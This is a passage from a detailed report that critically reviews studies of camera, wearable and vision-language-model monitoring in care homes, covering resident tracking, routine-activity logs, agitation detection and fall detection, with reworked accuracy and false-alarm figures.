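| Carnegie Mellon, without faces | 58% | 58% | 82 |
| Carnegie Mellon, with faces | 88% | 88% | 48 |

The university's press release, *Carnegie Mellon Method Uses Network of Cameras to Track People* (2013), gives only the sensitivities. It describes the result without face recognition as not much better than one of the existing methods. But the precision was far higher, because the floor-occupancy method reported nearly 85,000 false positions. Carts and people in the long corridors caused these errors.

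Faces accounted for most of the remaining improvement, even though the software could recognise them in fewer than 10% of frames. The software needed calibrated cameras and hand-labelled start and end positions for each of the 29 tracks. The particle filter was given only the start positions, and the floor-occupancy method had no labels, so the comparison favoured the new software. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the software would have difficulty in a crowd where everyone wore the same colour, which could be a problem where staff wear uniforms.

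The 88% also doesn't measure whether the software identified the right person. *Long-Term Identity-Aware Multi-Person Tracking for Surveillance Video Summarization* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a stricter score that required both the right place and the right person. It also removed the hand-labelled start and end positions. On the same six minutes, an improved tracker had a sensitivity of 75.5% and a precision of 86.5%. Over 7 hours and 45 minutes, with 49 people, the figures dropped to 57.1% and 64.8%.

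The longer test is more relevant to a care home, but its detector found only upright people. The software therefore did not track residents while they were sitting or using wheelchairs, which left out some of the people who most need monitoring. It also needed a gallery of faces prepared in advance, although the researchers point out that a home would have to prepare its residents' gallery only once.

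The researchers then turned the tracks into a "visual diary" for three residents. The diary used simple rules to record when a resident changed rooms, sat down or stood up. Two people who stayed within seven feet of each other for eight seconds counted as interacting. Annotators found 184 real events, and the diary contained 52% of them. Only 38% of the diary's entries were correct, so about 155 of its roughly 250 entries were wrong.

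The diary was more accurate about residents' location and posture than about their social contact. Its entries for which room a resident was in and whether they were sitting or upright were correct 81% of the time, but they covered only about half of the time that residents spent in view of the cameras or nearby. Its estimates of time spent with other people had a precision of 28.5% and a sensitivity of 34.1%, so it would have been a poor guide to loneliness. Detectors and face recognition have improved since then, but a modern system still has to follow residents when walls and doors block the cameras' view.

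### Recent studies of routine activity

Two recent camera studies took a different approach and avoided most of the identity problem. Both tested volunteers rather than residents.

*Vision-Based Activity Recognition for Unobtrusive Monitoring of the Elderly in Care Settings* (Ullah, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with four volunteers in a simulated care environment with four monitored rooms. The volunteers sat, stood, walked, lay down and moved between rooms. They also staged falls, long periods of inactivity and absences from their expected locations. The team recorded more than 150 hours. The abstract, however, describes real-world deployments in care home rooms and significant improvements in emergency response times.

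The software is much simpler than the six-step chain. It converts each video frame to greyscale, subtracts the previous frame and marks the pixels that changed by more than a set amount. If more than five of the last ten frames contain movement, it records "motion" for that room. The activity log therefore contains only the room, the time and whether there was motion. It could show that somebody was moving in the bedroom at breakfast time, but not that anybody ate. A second model compares each person's data with their usual routine and flags large deviations.

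This design is cheap, needs few labelled examples and can display people as moving outlines. But the researchers checked the logs only by comparing them with the footage, and report that the two matched. They did not calculate sensitivity, precision or false alarms per resident-day, and they give no measurements of response times. The study shows that the prototype can run in four rooms, but not how well it would work with a roommate, a carer and a moving curtain in the room.

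In *Monitoring Simulated Physical Weakness Using Detailed Behavioral Features and Personalized Modeling*, Chen, Raza and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested whether software can detect from the way people sit that they have become weaker. They monitored five healthy adults aged 25 to 60 in their own homes. To simulate weakness, the volunteers exercised for up to 30 minutes, until they felt tired. A camera recorded them before and after exercise as they read, used a computer, ate, napped or watched television. The volunteers started the recordings and labelled the activities themselves, so the software did not have to identify the person or, in the main tests, the activity.

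The system deleted the images after extracting 62 measures of movement and inactivity, such as the speed of the left side of the body and the number of rests lasting more than a minute. It measured how patches of the image moved between frames instead of estimating poses. In the team's earlier tests, this method estimated movement speed more accurately than pose estimation did. It also works for small hand movements, which matter when someone spends most of the day in a chair.

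Across 260 recordings, three types of model distinguished normal recordings from weak ones with average accuracies of 0.71, 0.84 and 0.82. Always answering "weak" would have scored about 0.63. The team then selected the best activities, measures and time window for each person and combined the results for each day, which raised accuracy to 0.97. The most accurate model on this small dataset was a Bayesian network, which outperformed two neural networks. It represents how variables such as health, activity and movement depend on one another.

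The score of 0.97 is probably too high. The researchers chose the best settings with the same cross-validation that produced the score, and they shuffled the samples, so recordings from one day could appear in both the training and the test data. One volunteer supplied 178 of the 260 recordings and another only seven. Two volunteers usually exercised in the morning, so most of their "weak" recordings came from the afternoon, and a model could often label them correctly from the time of day without detecting any weakness.

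The team also tested anomaly detection, which is closer to what a care home would need. They trained models only on normal days and checked whether the models fitted weak days less well. Only two volunteers had enough data for this test. The average scores of normal and weak days differed by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.74, which is better than chance but far below 0.97.

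### From a personal baseline to a warning of decline

People's movements changed in different ways when they were tired. During periods of movement, one of the Edinburgh volunteers moved the left side of the body 15% more slowly after exercise, while another moved it 43% faster. A rule such as "warn staff when a resident slows down" would have missed the second volunteer, and no single set of measures worked for all five. This is a good reason to compare residents with their own past movements rather than with an average.

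The simplest personal baseline is an average and a standard deviation. Suppose a resident takes an average of 14 seconds to walk from her bed to her armchair over the first four weeks, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If she takes 18 seconds one morning, she is two standard deviations above her baseline. If her times follow a bell curve, she will be at least this slow by chance on about 2.3% of mornings. A home that tracks ten such measures for each of 40 residents makes 400 comparisons a day, so it can expect about nine false warnings a day at this threshold.

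Weekly averages vary less than daily measurements. If each morning is independent, the standard deviation of a seven-day average is 2/√7, or about 0.76 seconds. The home could set the threshold at three standard deviations above the average, or 16.3 seconds, and expect about one false warning every two weeks from the same 400 measures. In practice, a sore knee affects several mornings in a row, so false warnings would be more common. Staff would also wait up to a week for a warning they might have wanted on the first day.

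The home must also decide whether the baseline should move. If the software compares each week with the previous four, it adapts to a new walking frame, but also to decline. A resident who slows by a tenth of a second each day would take 20 seconds after two months instead of 14. Yet each weekly average would be only 1.75 seconds above that of the previous four weeks, too little to trigger a warning. A fixed baseline would reveal her decline, but staff must be able to reset it after a known change. More complex methods, including neural networks called autoencoders, can learn the normal pattern across many measures at once, but the home must still decide whether that pattern should be updated over time.

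A warning shows only that the data have changed. The cause might be an infection, a new medicine or a camera that a cleaner has knocked. To find out whether warnings are right, researchers would need to set the rule for issuing them in advance and run it for months with real residents. The clinicians recording infections, hospital admissions and lasting loss of mobility would need to be kept from seeing the warnings. Otherwise they would examine the residents with warnings more closely and find more illness, which would make the system look better than it is.

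Researchers should also compare the results with how often residents normally fall ill. If 20% of warnings precede an illness within a week, the system is useful when illness normally occurs in 2% of weeks, but nearly useless when it occurs in 18%. They should also report how long before staff noticed the problem the warning came, because a warning on Thursday is of little use if a nurse noticed the problem on Tuesday. The Edinburgh and Essex studies don't provide this evidence, since neither followed residents to see whose health declined.

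### What vision-language models add

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe activities that aren't on a predefined list, such as knitting, as well as objects, other people and what led up to an event. A conventional classifier might record that a resident stopped eating at 7:52, while a vision-language model could add that she pushed the tray away after the carer reached across her.

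How much of this benefit people get depends on how they use the model. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study of stroke rehabilitation, used a prompt that listed activities such as combing hair and drinking and included the instruction "Always respond with an activity, even if uncertain." This makes the answers easy to score, but it brings back the problem of the fixed list. In a care log, it would also produce entries that look certain even when the video is unclear.

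The sequence of events can change what an action means. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person with dementia who pushes a carer's hand away while getting dressed. The push is probably a startled reaction if the carer has just reached for the person's arm without warning, but pain is more likely if nothing provoked it. To test whether models can make such distinctions, the researchers collected 94 clips from carer training videos, in which actors play the people with dementia, and used language models to help write 2,023 multiple-choice questions.

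They then checked how much of each clip a reference model needed to answer each question by giving it no images, one image, all the images in random order, or all the images in the right order. They had written 77.7% of the questions to depend on the order of events, but only 34.8% did. The model could answer 49.8% without images, using only general knowledge and the wording of the question.

The best of the 12 models tested answered about 85% of all questions correctly, but on questions that required seeing the images in order, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on average. One leading open model did no better than chance when judging whether a carer had responded appropriately. The danger for a care log is that an entry may describe a typical breakfast rather than the one in the video. Such entries may be well written and usually right, which makes the errors harder to spot.

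Footage from real homes causes similar difficulties. *OpenHome* (2026) tested 32 vision-language models with 2,254 questions about 1,118 clips from home cameras, some of them dark, partly blocked or cut off before the event ended. Even the strongest model struggled to count events and put them in order. A log needs both abilities, since it might have to show how many times a resident got up in the night and whether she took her tablets before or after eating.

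The gap between the best closed models and those with openly available weights was widest on tasks such as judging what a person intended and how the homeowner should respond. This matters to a nursing home that wants to keep its video in the building, because it can run an open model on its own computers but usually has to send images to an outside company to use a closed one.

One remedy is to let the software withhold an answer when it is uncertain. In *ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), several models describe a clip from a home camera, analyse whether anything unusual is happening, and then reconsider their answers using extra information, such as a set of rules. The system then calculates an uncertainty score, S = α₁S_data + α₂S_task + α₃S_ref, where the α values are weights and the three terms measure how much the descriptions differ, how much the analyses differ, and how often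 the models change their first answer. If the score is high, the system withholds its answer and can refer the clip to a person.

A care home's log could then have fewer false entries, such as breakfasts that residents never ate, and more entries marked "unclear". Staff would have to spend time watching the unclear clips, and the home would have to keep the images until someone could review them.

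## Detecting agitation and aggression

A few weeks of recordings give software plenty of meals to learn from, but far fewer episodes of agitation or aggression. These terms cover pacing, pushing, hitting, kicking, grabbing and throwing, which some papers call "behaviours of risk". One resident may hit out twice a week and another may throw a cup once a month, and the two episodes look nothing alike. Few homes could collect enough labelled examples for supervised classification.

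Many researchers therefore use anomaly detection. They train a model only on ordinary behaviour, which is easy to record in quantity, and treat whatever the model fits badly as a possible episode. Nobody has to list the behaviours in advance. However, the model flags anything unfamiliar, even a harmless event such as a mattress delivery. It can also miss agitation that looks familiar, such as an hour of pacing in the corridor, because any five-second clip of it looks like an ordinary walk.

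### The Toronto footage and its labels

Most early camera systems for agitation used simulated data, or their developers did not say whether the people in the videos had dementia. *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras* (Mishra, Ballester and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of real episodes from a specialised dementia unit at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute. Three hallway cameras filmed nine residents, aged 66 to 93, between 2017 and 2019. Private rooms had no cameras. The cameras did not record sound, so the labels leave out shouting.

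The team selected about 93.5 hours of video per camera from the 30 minutes before and after each episode that staff had documented. An episode that staff missed could therefore appear in the data only if it happened within 30 minutes of a documented one.

Two research assistants independently watched the selected video and marked every episode of physical agitation. One marked 305 episodes and the other 383. They agreed 99% of the time, yet their Cohen's kappa was only 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

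Both figures can be true because agitation is rare. It filled about 1% of the video that the team used for training and testing. Suppose each assistant marks 100 seconds out of 10,000:

| | Second assistant: agitation | Second assistant: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant: agitation | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First assistant: none | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |

They agree on 9,900 of the 10,000 seconds, or 99%. But two people who each marked 1% of the seconds at random would agree 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 of the time, or 98.02%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the observers fill:

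κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

Nearly all the seconds they agree on are ones in which nothing happened. They agree on 50 of the 150 seconds that at least one of them marked.

As with rare falls, a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" at detecting agitation would mean very little on footage like this. It is also uncertain which moments count as agitation. If the first assistant's marks served as the reference labels, the second assistant's sensitivity and precision would both be 50%. Some of a detector's apparent errors will be cases on which two trained people also disagree.

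The Toronto team counted an episode if either assistant had marked it. If both had marked it but with different start or end times, the team kept only the overlap, so an alarm a few seconds early could count as false.

### How an autoencoder scores five seconds of video

The software cuts the video into five-second windows. Each window has 75 greyscale frames of 64 by 64 pixels, which makes 307,200 brightness values between 0 and 1. Doubling the width and height of the frames brought no consistent improvement.

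An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses the window into a much smaller set of numbers, and the second half tries to rebuild the window from them. The small set can't hold every detail, so a network trained on ordinary video learns to rebuild what is common there, such as walls, handrails and people walking past. It should rebuild two people grappling less accurately, because its training video contained nothing similar.

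The reconstruction error measures how much worse:

E = (1/N) Σ (I − O)²

Here I is the brightness of a pixel in the original, O is its brightness in the reconstruction, and N is the number of pixels in the window (307,200). If every pixel is wrong by 0.1, E is 0.01. When E exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

Because E adds up errors over the whole picture, it depends on how much of the picture a person fills. An object of width L at distance Z from the camera covers an area of (fL/Z)², where f is the camera's focal length. A carer 2 metres from the camera therefore covers 16 times as many pixels as she would at 8 metres. If the network rebuilds her with the same error per pixel at both distances, she adds 16 times as much error when she is near. She also hides much of the background, which the network rebuilds most accurately. As a result, an ordinary walk past the camera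 can score higher than a fight at the far end of the corridor.

Mishra and colleagues tried to correct this by multiplying each pixel's squared error by its distance from the camera:

E_depth = (1/N) Σ Z (I − O)²

The hallway cameras don't measure distance, so a second neural network estimates the distance, Z, from the picture. With the error weighted by Z, the nearby carer adds four times as much error as the distant one instead of 16 times. The paper derives this weight after taking the square root of the score, but its formula applies it to the squared error. The weight would have to be Z² to give both carers the same score.

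Choosing the threshold is difficult when the training data contain no agitation. The team used crowded scenes, large objects and other unusual but harmless activities as stand-ins, and picked the threshold that best separated these from ordinary video. But crowds and large objects had caused false alarms in the team's earlier work, so a threshold chosen this way may not separate agitation from a crowd well.

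### Results on three cameras

The table compares the team's earlier autoencoder with the new version, which has both the depth weighting and the new threshold. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary windows that set off an alarm, or 1 minus specificity.

| Camera | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier | 0.844 | 94.5% | 37.2% |
| 1 | Depth-weighted | 0.852 | 93.9% | 31.6% |
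| 2 | Earlier | 0.810 | 94.9% | 38.9% |
| 2 | Depth-weighted | 0.810 | 84.4% | 31.4% |
| 3 | Earlier | 0.765 | 91.9% | 47.0% |
| 3 | Depth-weighted | 0.768 | 73.0% | 28.6% |

On camera 1, the new version was a modest improvement, with fewer false alarms and almost no loss of sensitivity. On cameras 2 and 3, it also raised fewer false alarms but missed many more episodes. AUROC hardly changed, which suggests most of the difference on those two cameras came from a stricter threshold rather than better recognition. Both versions did worst on camera 3, probably because a wall blocked much of its view.

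These results come from models trained and tested on video from the same camera. When the team trained the model on camera 2 and tested it on camera 1, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.796. In the other direction, it fell from 0.81 to 0.77. Both cameras filmed the same group of people in the same unit, so a home that bought a system trained elsewhere could see a larger drop.

The results also depend heavily on one woman, who accounts for 121 of the 181 event windows on camera 1 and 364 of the 512 on all three cameras. On camera 1, AUROC for individual residents ranged from 0.695 to 0.905, and the software generally did better with residents whose episodes were less varied. Most of the other residents contributed so few episodes that it is unclear how well the software would work for a new resident.

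### How many alarms would staff get?

The test video from camera 1 contained 181 windows with agitation and about 2,329 without. The software detected about 170 of the 181 (a sensitivity of 0.939), but it also flagged about 736 windows without agitation (a false positive rate of 0.316). Its precision was therefore about 19%, meaning that about 170 of the 906 windows it flagged contained agitation.

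The false alarms came from just over three hours of ordinary video, which works out at nearly four a minute from one camera.

That result is favourable because about 7% of the test windows contained agitation. The unit admits people with severe behavioural symptoms, and Mishra and colleagues expect episodes to be less frequent in a standard home. If one window in 1,000 contained an episode, there would be 100 such windows in 100,000, or about 139 hours of video. The software would detect 94 of them, but it would also flag 31,568 of the 99,900 windows without agitation. Precision would drop to 0.3%, so a carer would have to check about 337 flagged windows to find one that contained an episode.

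A product could combine neighbouring flagged windows into one alarm, or wait for several in a row. Either would spare staff many interruptions, but waiting could miss a shove, which may last only one or two windows. For half of the flagged windows to be real at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%, more than 300 times lower than in the study, and adjusting the threshold further won't achieve that.

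The same software looks more useful for searching recordings than for calling staff. On camera 1 it flagged 36% of the test video, and that 36% contained 94% of the event windows. A psychiatrist who wanted to know what happened before each outburst could skip nearly two thirds of the footage and miss little. But the home would have to record its corridors and keep the video until somebody had watched it.

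### Wristbands and nursing shifts

A wristband can monitor residents in their bedrooms, where corridor cameras can't see, and can detect signs of agitation other than movement. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, a review of wearable and other sensors, points out that agitation includes anger and distress, which may change a person's heart rate or skin conductance before anyone notices a change in behaviour.

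*Tracking agitation in people living with dementia in a care environment* (Khan, Sooriyakumaran and colleagues, 2021) reports on 600 days of data collected from 20 people in the same Toronto unit. Their wristbands measured acceleration, pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. The researchers wanted to improve the written record rather than call staff, so their software only had to determine whether agitation occurred during each eight-hour nursing shift.

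Nurses already scored residents at the end of each shift on the Pittsburgh Agitation Scale, which rates vocal outbursts, restlessness, aggression and resistance to care from 0 to 4. About 15% of the scores were missing, and nurses often gave low scores to shifts in which their own notes described an episode. The researchers therefore took their reference labels from the notes and checked them against video.

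Of the 693 shifts with sensor data, 140 included agitation. A full shift produces about 1.8 million readings per sensor after processing, but the models had only one yes-or-no label per shift to learn from. The team summarised each shift in 49 numbers, such as a signal's average and largest sudden change. The best of the first models had an AUROC of 0.717. A one-minute episode barely affects an eight-hour average, so the team tried leaving out the longer recordings, which raised the best AUROC to 0.779.

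Even that modest figure of 0.779 is probably too high, because it is the best result from trying many maximum lengths and three types of model. The researchers also divided the data by shift, so shifts from the same resident could appear in both training and test data. The data don't cover nights, because the wristbands came off at bedtime to charge.

Separate models for each resident may work better. In another study, summarised in *Data-Driven Virtual Reality Environment Recommendation for Long-Term Care Residents*, Andrea Iaboni and colleagues fitted 17 residents with wristbands for up to eight weeks and trained a model for each person. The median AUROC was 0.87, and the most informative signals differed greatly between residents. This figure isn't directly comparable with Khan and colleagues' result because the models did not classify whole shifts. Staff must also record enough episodes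 for each new resident before a personal model can learn from them, and the resident may need help most in the first weeks after a move.

Farina, Smith and colleagues reviewed 19 reports on systems meant to detect agitation in real time (*Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia*, 2025). In one study, participants were more likely to take off a wearable when they were most agitated, so data from those periods were more likely to be missing. In another, a system with several kinds of sensor detected only 54% of the episodes that people had reported. The median sample was 10 people, and more than half of the reports came from two projects.

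### Six minutes' warning

If software could recognise agitation before it became visible, a carer might have time to turn off a loud television or offer a walk. *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* (Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system predicted episodes at least six minutes in advance in all ten participants, who were patients with severe dementia at Ontario Shores, a Canadian mental health hospital. They wore a wristband for one to three days on three occasions, while cameras filmed them in the common areas and software converted their images to stick figures.

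The researchers got the six-minute figure by looking back at the wristband signals before each known episode and marking by hand the point at which the pattern seemed to change. One participant's pulse, for instance, was normally 55 to 80 beats a minute but rose to 90 to 110 about seven minutes before an episode. A walk to the dining room might have the same effect. The team did not test the change as a warning on new days, so nobody knows how often it would give a false alarm.

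The detection results look even better, with accuracy of up to 99% from the wristband and an AUROC of 0.99 from video. However, the team's test method inflates the video model's score. The software cut the video into 30-second windows that started one second apart, so neighbouring windows shared 29 seconds of footage. The researchers then randomly assigned 70% of the windows to training and 30% to testing. The chance that both neighbours of a typical test window were also in the test set is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so about 91% of test windows had a near-copy in the training data. A model could score well by memorising the footage, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect an episode on another day.

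The number of episodes is also unclear. *A Novel Multimodal System to Predict Agitation in People with Dementia* (Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues, 2024) described the first three participants and reported six episodes of 2 to 23 minutes. The 2025 paper gives the same count for ten participants, with at least 20 minutes of agitation each. Ten such participants would have at least 200 minutes in total, but six episodes of at most 23 minutes add up to no more than 138. Either each participant had six episodes or the count was never updated.

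This study gives care homes a hypothesis to test but not a reason to buy a system, however attractive they find claims of early warning.

### From episodes to triggers

Several recent projects focus more on the conditions that make an outburst likely than on detecting the outburst itself. Healio (2025) reports on Minder, a British study of people with dementia in their own homes, which had recruited 127 participants. Its researchers used machine learning to look for the conditions under which agitation occurs. In a home study that Kadem and colleagues describe, a low breathing rate and bright artificial light were the main indicators of agitation in weekly data. A carer can dim the lamps, but they may have been on because the person was already awake and upset, and weekly data can't show which came first.

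*Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia* (Bono, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Belgian platform for care institutions that combines body, location and room sensors with short assessments by staff to find out what triggers each person's agitation. EMJ's *What wearables reveal about sleep and long term care routines* describes another group's study, which used location wristbands to follow 47 residents of a dementia unit for up to 16 weeks. The group used the distance each resident moved every 15 minutes to calculate measures of rest and activity, which were related to disturbed sleep and agitation.

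### Agitation as communication

The interest in triggers reflects an old objection to detecting agitation at all. A person who can no longer say "my hip hurts" or "I need the toilet" may express this by pushing away the carer who tries to move them. Critics fear that if a device reports the push as "aggression", staff will stop the behaviour and leave the hip untreated.

Brain disease is probably only part of the explanation. *How do care home staff understand, manage and respond to agitation*, an interview study in UK care homes, cites earlier research in which 45% of residents with moderate or severe dementia had clinically significant agitation. If brain damage were the only cause, agitation would be expected to rise steadily with the severity of dementia, but it did not. *Environmental Triggers of Specific Subtypes of Agitation in People With Dementia* describes a theory in which agitation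 begins when the demands on a person exceed their tolerance for stress, which is lower later in the day. Under this theory, a resident who copes with a noisy dining room at breakfast may become agitated there at supper.

The same paper gives the International Psychogeriatric Association's definition of agitation. The behaviour must persist or recur for at least two weeks, seriously affect the person's relationships or daily activities, and not be fully explained by another condition. A five-second window is too short to show that behaviour meets this definition. A camera can detect a push, but someone still has to check whether a condition such as a urinary infection explains it.

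Staff may not look for the cause of a resident's agitation. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia as a Means of Communication* cites interviews with 48 staff in 18 long-term care facilities, who tended to interpret residents' behaviour as a sign of disease. *BPSD reconsidered* argues that clinicians should rule out unmet needs before they label behaviour as BPSD, the clinical abbreviation for such symptoms. The usual alternative to looking for a cause is medication. Antipsychotic use in Canadian long-term care homes had gradually declined but has been rising again since 2020, according to Hospital News' *Compassionate care for older adults with dementia*.

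The choice of reference labels can build the habit of medicating agitation into the software. In *Identifying Digital Biomarkers of Dementia-Related Agitation*, Au-Yeung, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied residents of memory care facilities with wearables, bed mats and motion sensors. Their preliminary data covered seven episodes, all of which staff had reported and treated with drugs. The researchers call the increase in medication undesirable, but a model trained on such labels would learn to recognise the episodes that staff medicate. If a carer had calmed a distressed resident by taking her to the toilet, the model would treat that episode as ordinary behaviour.

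Developers mostly accept the critics' account of agitation but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Khan and colleagues call agitation a symptom that communicates distress. They argue that homes should therefore track it, because an increase may be the first sign of delirium or worsening pain, and a record over time shows whether a remedy is working. The Ontario Shores system saves the five minutes before and after each episode so that clinicians can look for triggers. Iaboni, a co-author of both Toronto papers, is working on how the results appear to staff. AMS's *Designing compassionate AI for use in dementia care* describes her plan to design dashboards with carers and dementia experts, then test whether the design affects how well staff recognise a resident's distress and whether they respond with compassion.

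Other researchers try to detect the need behind the agitation, such as pain. *Pain Assessment for Patients with Dementia and Communication Impairment* (Snene, Graf and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study of wearables for detecting pain in older patients who can't describe it. If an alert shows that a resident may be in pain, the carer at least knows what to check first.

The developers' reply persuasively describes what monitoring could do, but there is much less evidence about what it does in practice. Only four of the 19 reports that Farina and colleagues reviewed linked detection to any intervention, and neither the Toronto papers nor the Ontario Shores papers report what staff did after an alarm. A trial could settle the question by comparing how often staff in homes with and without a detector checked an agitated resident for pain, hunger or a full bladder, and how often they gave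 a sedative.

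## Testing a fall detector in occupied rooms

Anyone testing a fall detector has to decide first which events count as falls. Residents sometimes fall from standing to the floor, but they also lower themselves to the floor on purpose, slide slowly off the edge of a bed, or topple into a carer's arms.

### What counts as a fall

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2014) gives the usual definition of a fall, "inadvertently coming to rest on the ground, floor or other lower level", and excludes deliberate moves onto furniture. It also warns that many studies of falls give no working definition. A resident who kneels to look for a slipper has not fallen by the WHO definition, but a radar on the wall may register a similar drop in height.

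US nursing homes have used a wider definition of a fall since October 2025, when the manual for the Minimum Data Set changed. Kaldy (2026) explains in *A Fresh Look at Falls* that it includes a resident who is pushed over, and one who starts to fall but grabs a handrail in time or lands in a carer's arms. The manual's examples of where a fall can end, as quoted by AAPACN, an association for nurses in this sector, include a bed, a chair and a bedside mat. A detector that looks for a body on the floor will miss a resident who loses her balance and drops back into her armchair. Its count of falls will therefore differ from the home's federal returns, even when each is correct under its own definition.

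When nobody sees what happened, staff may record a fall that didn't occur. CMS's *Home Health J1800/J1900 Errata*, the federal guidance for home care, lets staff identify a fall when they find a patient on the floor. A video might show that the patient sat down there deliberately.

Even on video, it is not always clear whether a resident has fallen. In *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia*, Jones, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested how well trained people recognise falls on screen. Four researchers in North Carolina practised with a set of criteria until they made no mistakes, then independently reviewed 100 clips from six assisted living communities, taken from a database of residents on the ground. By the study's reference standard, 50 of the clips contained a fall.

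The raters recognised 41 of the 50 falls, a sensitivity of 82%. They labelled 44 clips as falls, and 41 of those (93.2%) showed real falls. Jones and colleagues report this percentage as specificity, but it is precision. The other three clips were non-falls, so specificity was 47 of 50, or 94%. Precision and specificity are close here only because half the clips contained falls.

The raters agreed perfectly with the reference standard when a resident went down from standing, squatting or kneeling, but they had trouble when a resident descended slowly from a bed to the floor. Two of the six authors work for SafelyYou, which develops video fall detection.

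These errors limit what any test can show. A detector that matched the reference standard on all 100 clips would appear to miss three falls and raise nine false alarms if testers scored it against the raters instead.

A home can avoid some of this difficulty by checking whether somebody is on the floor and still there a minute later, instead of trying to detect the fall itself. After interviewing medical professionals, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, labeled lying on the ground after a fall separately from the fall. An alarm based on time on the floor would also help a resident who sat down on purpose and can't get up, but it would sometimes call staff to a resident who is comfortable there.

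### Staged falls and real ones

Real falls are hard to record in quantity. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that recording 100 of them takes about 100,000 days of monitoring. Developers therefore usually ask healthy volunteers to fall on purpose.

Le2i, a video dataset from 2013 in which nine people acted out falls and everyday activities, shows how good the results can look. Schneider and colleagues trained a modern video model on it and measured the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S):

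F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

The model's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 100% on Le2i's own test clips but 58.8% on videos of real accidents. Its score for recognising a person still on the ground after a fall dropped from 97.7% to 33.1%. The accident videos come from many indoor and outdoor settings and don't show care home residents, so the change of scene probably explains part of the drop.

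Wearables allow a cleaner comparison of staged and real falls, because an accelerometer doesn't record the room. Aderinola and colleagues trained six methods on 465 staged falls by 14 people with sensors at the waist, then tested them on 150 verified real falls by 54 people with sensors on the lower back. The five established methods had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.98 on staged falls and 0.37 to 0.62 on real ones. The method with the best staged score, a large pretrained model called Mantis, detected 99% of staged falls but only 37% of real ones.

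Volunteers who stage falls know they are about to fall. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) describes "intent-to-fall" cues in staged falls, along with body mechanics that differ from those of frail older people. Volunteers also tend to get up at once, so the recordings contain few examples of someone who stays down.

Aderinola and colleagues found another difference by building a sixth method, simple enough for a person to read. After training on staged falls, its 20 strongest patterns for a fall all included a hard impact, above 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity. After training on real falls, the patterns also included impacts of 1.8 to 2.5 times gravity, which is the range for climbing stairs. A detector that expects a hard landing will miss softer ones, but accepting soft landings will make it confuse some of them with ordinary movement.

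Researchers have long known about this gap. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) retested 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls. The algorithms detected 57% of the falls on average and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

Training on real falls closes much of the gap. Aderinola and colleagues trained Mantis this way, and it reached an F1 of 0.83 on people whose data was not used in training. Most methods came close to their best scores with roughly 28 to 56 of the 112 training falls. A nursing home with 60 residents who each fall four times a year would have 60 falls in three months, so care homes could supply the missing data much faster than the estimate of 100,000 days suggests.

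### The Juntendo University study

*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a camera system on spontaneous falls in residents' own rooms. A team led from Juntendo University in Tokyo ran the test in a home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Seven residents who had fallen in the previous year took part for 22 to 63 days each. The team excluded people who had severe dementia or could not consent.

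A depth camera on the ceiling of each room recorded five images a second around the clock. Its built-in software located 18 points on the resident's body, tracked changes in posture and raised an alert when the movement met its criteria for a fall. Staff continued to record a fall when they saw it, heard a thud or learned of it from the resident.

Two researchers then reviewed all 6,272 valid hours of video without knowing what the software or the staff had found. They confirmed 74 falls by six of the seven residents. The study excluded one other fall because it happened outside the camera's view.

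Recordings from the first four residents exposed faults in the software, such as misplaced joints. The developers updated it, and the team then tested the new version on the other three residents, whose recordings had not been used for the update. The table's false-alarm counts and pre-update results are derived from the paper's published figures.

| | Before update | After update | Whole study |
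|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Resident-days | 122 | 145 | 267 |
| Real falls | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| Falls the system detected | 16 (40.0%) | 23 (67.6%) | 39 (52.7%) |
| Falls staff reported | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (29.4%) | 21 (28.4%) |
| False alarms | 15 | 32 | 47 |
| Precision of the system | 51.6% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

The updated system detected more than twice as many falls as staff reported, which is the best argument for it. However, it raised more false alarms, 0.22 per resident-day compared with 0.12 before. Kamo and colleagues caution that the update may not explain the higher sensitivity, because the residents were different. The 95% confidence interval for the 67.6% sensitivity runs from 49.5% to 82.6%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 34 falls by three people as independent events.

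The software is proprietary, so other researchers can't rerun it. The authors' affiliations include Sunwels, the company that operates the home.

### How many falls staff miss

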